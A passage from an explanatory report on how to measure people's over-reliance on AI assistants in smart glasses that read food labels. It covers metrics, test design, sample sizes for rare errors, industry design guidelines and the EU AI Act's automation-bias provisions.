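The difference affects what the team should fix. Suppose the labels had been harder to read, and people's first answers were wrong in 90 of the 200 cases. If the assistant led them to change only ten of their 110 right answers, the over-reliance rate would still be 50%, but relative self-reliance would be 91%. Telling these people to trust themselves more would help little. They need labels they can read, perhaps in an enlarged picture.

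Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if people using the AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. In the first example, people alone were right 80% of the time, the assistant 90%, and people with the assistant 90.5%. The glasses would narrowly pass this test if the half-point lead isn't due to chance, even though people accepted half of the assistant's wrong answers. An average isn't enough when some mistakes could put a guest in hospital, so the team should also count missed allergens and false alarms separately.

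A design can improve one of the relative measures and worsen the other. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. The estimates were imprecise, and the drop in self-reliance could have been between about 1% and 20%.

For answers on a scale, such as a distance, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift towards the AI's answer:

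weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a wearer thinks a bus stop is 100 metres away, hears "200 metres" from the assistant and settles on 160, the weight is 0.6. The weight measures how much she changed her estimate, but not whether she was right to change it. If the stop was 110 metres away, she would have done better to ignore the advice.

### When asking first changes the result

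Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, this step was one of the forcing designs that reduced over-reliance. A test that includes it may therefore make the glasses look safer than they are, unless the finished product includes it too.

Extra groups can solve this. One group answers before hearing the assistant, a second hears it straight away, as buyers would, and a third reads the same labels with no assistant, which gives a fairer baseline than random choice. If the second group misses the allergen on 55% of the packets where the assistant is wrong, and the third group misses it on 20% of the same packets, the assistant's advice accounts for about 35 of the 55 percentage points.

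The third group is also useful when participants can't give a meaningful answer before asking the assistant. Someone who has never been to a town can't say which way its station is, but a team can still see how many people find it with a map alone.

### Questionnaires, gaze and response time

Trust questionnaires are cheap and can show whether people want to keep using a product, but they are weak predictors of how people use its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed it, so their reports accounted for only about 18% of the differences between people. Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighting the words behind the AI's advice raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a result at the edge of statistical significance, while average trust barely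 changed (4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them).

The team might learn more by asking users "How many of the next 20 labels will the assistant read correctly?" than by asking whether they agree that "I can trust the AI", because it can compare the predicted number with the actual one. The team should ask this before and after the planted errors, because Rejc's headset study couldn't show whether trust had led people to follow errors or catching errors had lowered their trust.

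Gaze data can show that a participant didn't check the assistant's answer. If she never looks at the ingredients list, she can't have compared it with the answer. Looking at the list is weaker evidence that she did compare them, since people in Rejc's study followed wrong instructions despite looking at the correct manual. The eye tracker may also be slightly off, and a small error can move the recorded gaze from the ingredients to the cooking instructions on a packet held at arm's length. If the glasses on sale have no eye tracker, the team has to test on different hardware, which may change how people behave.

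Response time is ambiguous in a similar way. A participant who accepts an answer within a second may not have checked it, or she may have read the label beforehand and heard what she expected. Comparing the advice with the participant's first answer helps, because a quick "yes" is more worrying when the two conflict. A slow response can mean careful checking, but it can also mean confusion or small print.

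Time limits, like the one in the coffee-machine experiment, can also skew the results, because the trials that run over may be the ones in which people were catching an error. The team should report those trials separately instead of discarding them.

### Why one session isn't enough

An hour-long laboratory test can reveal some complacency, as the 1993 flight simulation did, but participants in that simulation had several tasks and frequent faults to deal with. People trying new glasses while a researcher watches are probably more alert than they will be at home two months later.

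Wearers also accumulate good answers slowly in daily life. If a wearer asks ten questions a day and the assistant gets one in 100 wrong, she will get a wrong answer about every ten days, and she may not recognise it. After two months, she could have heard 600 answers and noticed two mistakes.

Raees and Papangelis write that researchers have paid too little attention to how reliance develops over time, and that most studies measure it separately for each interaction. In a two-week phone study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, one participant gradually stopped cross-checking. That study didn't involve a headset or planted errors, so it can't show how fast over-reliance grows among people who wear an assistant all day.

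A team could test whether people check the assistant less as they get used to it by lending glasses to 60 people for eight weeks. Half would take the packet test in the first week and again in the last, and the other half only in the last. If the people who take their first test in week eight accept more wrong answers than the others did in week one, checking has probably declined. Retesting the same people could hide a decline, because encountering errors in the first test may make them more careful, as it did in the training experiment by Bahner and colleagues. The team would also need to keep the same model for all eight weeks, or it won't know whether the wearers changed or the assistant did.

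The team could also check a random sample of the answers people get at home, which would show the errors that occur in everyday lighting. To judge an answer, the team needs the picture it was based on. Google's *AI in your app*, a guide for developers of glasses apps, advises them to collect as little data as possible, process it and then discard it. The team would therefore need the wearer's explicit consent for an audit, and some way to protect other people in the pictures.

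### How many trials a rare error needs

If a test finds no failures, the failure rate may still be too high. Suppose the assistant reads n labels that list an allergen and catches it every time. If its true chance of missing one is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, the solution is close to

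p = 3/n

If the assistant misses none of 300 labels, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate is no more than about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 labels without a miss. With one miss in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 475 labels with only one miss to lower it to 1%.

An error rate of one per cent may still be far too high. If wearers accept half of the wrong answers, as in the invented test, the assistant and the wearer would both miss the allergen in up to five of every 1,000 packets that contain one. If 100,000 customers each check one such packet a week, they could miss the allergen in up to 500 packets a week.

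A test of over-reliance needs enough wrong answers, because participants can over-rely only when the assistant is wrong. Suppose participants check 2,000 packets, the assistant is wrong about only 20, and nobody accepts any of those 20 answers. The over-reliance rate could still be as high as 14%, because only those 20 answers count toward the estimate.

Responses from the same person are also unlikely to be independent, because someone careful enough to reject one wrong answer will probably reject the others. Suppose 75 participants each see four wrong answers and reject them all. If the 300 rejections were independent, the bound would be 1%. If each person always reacted the same way, the test would contain only 75 independent observations, and the bound would be about 4%. The correct bound lies between these, so recruiting more people helps more than giving the same people more packets.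 The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had about 309 participants on average, compared with 32 in the coffee-machine experiment and 18 who encountered Rejc's planted errors.

The team can save money by using photographs of thousands of labels to measure how often the assistant is wrong, and recruiting participants only to measure how often people accept its mistakes. The photographs have to include dim kitchens, curved jars and shots taken through greasy lenses, because testing on 3,000 well-lit boxes would provide little information about the assistant's accuracy in those conditions.

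### What makers ask developers to do

The best-known guidelines cover what users should know about errors. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) ask designers to "help the user understand how often the AI system may make mistakes". Google's *Set the right expectations*, a chapter of its AI design guidebook, recommends being clear about limitations, especially when the stakes are high. It argues that admitting a possible error may lower trust in one prediction but lead people to use the product more in the long run. A team can follow both guidelines by printing a one-sentence warning on the box, but the students in the 1999 experiment followed wrong instructions even after a warning of this kind.

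Guidance for glasses and headsets deals more with comfort and smooth conversation. Google's advice for Android XR recommends that an AI agent be concise and unobtrusive, and its *Design principles* for the same glasses say apps should feel like "a natural extension of the user's perception". That aim is sensible for a clock or a navigation arrow but risky for an assistant that sometimes misreads labels, because people don't normally check their own perception against a second source. Neither page explains how to test what users do with a wrong answer.

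Meta's *Voice*, a guide for headset developers updated in March 2026, recommends some of the right behaviour: confirming what the user meant, asking a follow-up question when a request is ambiguous, and offering alternatives after an error. But for interactions that combine voice with other inputs, it suggests measuring user satisfaction and task completion. If the assistant misread a jar and told a man that the sauce contained no peanuts, and he believed it and finished cooking, he would score well on both.

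Apple comes closer to a real test in a talk for developers, *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025). The talk covers the small language model built into Apple's devices, including its headsets, and isn't specifically about AR. The speakers tell developers not to rely on the model for facts they haven't verified, and to consider what happens when people act on its responses. For an app that invents bagel flavours, they suggest showing an allergy warning or filtering recipes by diet. They also recommend collecting test prompts, running them through the whole feature and repeating this when the model changes. These tests check what the app produces, so a team would still have to find out whether users read the allergy warning.

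### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the Act calls automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

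Ordinary consumer glasses probably fall outside Article 14. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Reading menus, parking signs or food labels for a private buyer doesn't obviously belong to any of these, although a wrong answer could hurt someone.

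Some uses could make the same glasses high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines class smartwatch systems that detect feelings from data such as heart rate as high-risk, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, so glasses that judged a person's mood from biometric data might also be high-risk. Glasses sold as a medical device could come under the Annex I rules. If police used glasses to identify people at a distance, Article 14 would normally require two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it, though EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement.

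Even where Article 14 applies, it requires companies only to make it possible for users to be aware of automation bias, and it sets no limit on over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning already had this awareness. Measuring their over-reliance rate with planted errors and comparing it to a set limit would have caught the problem.
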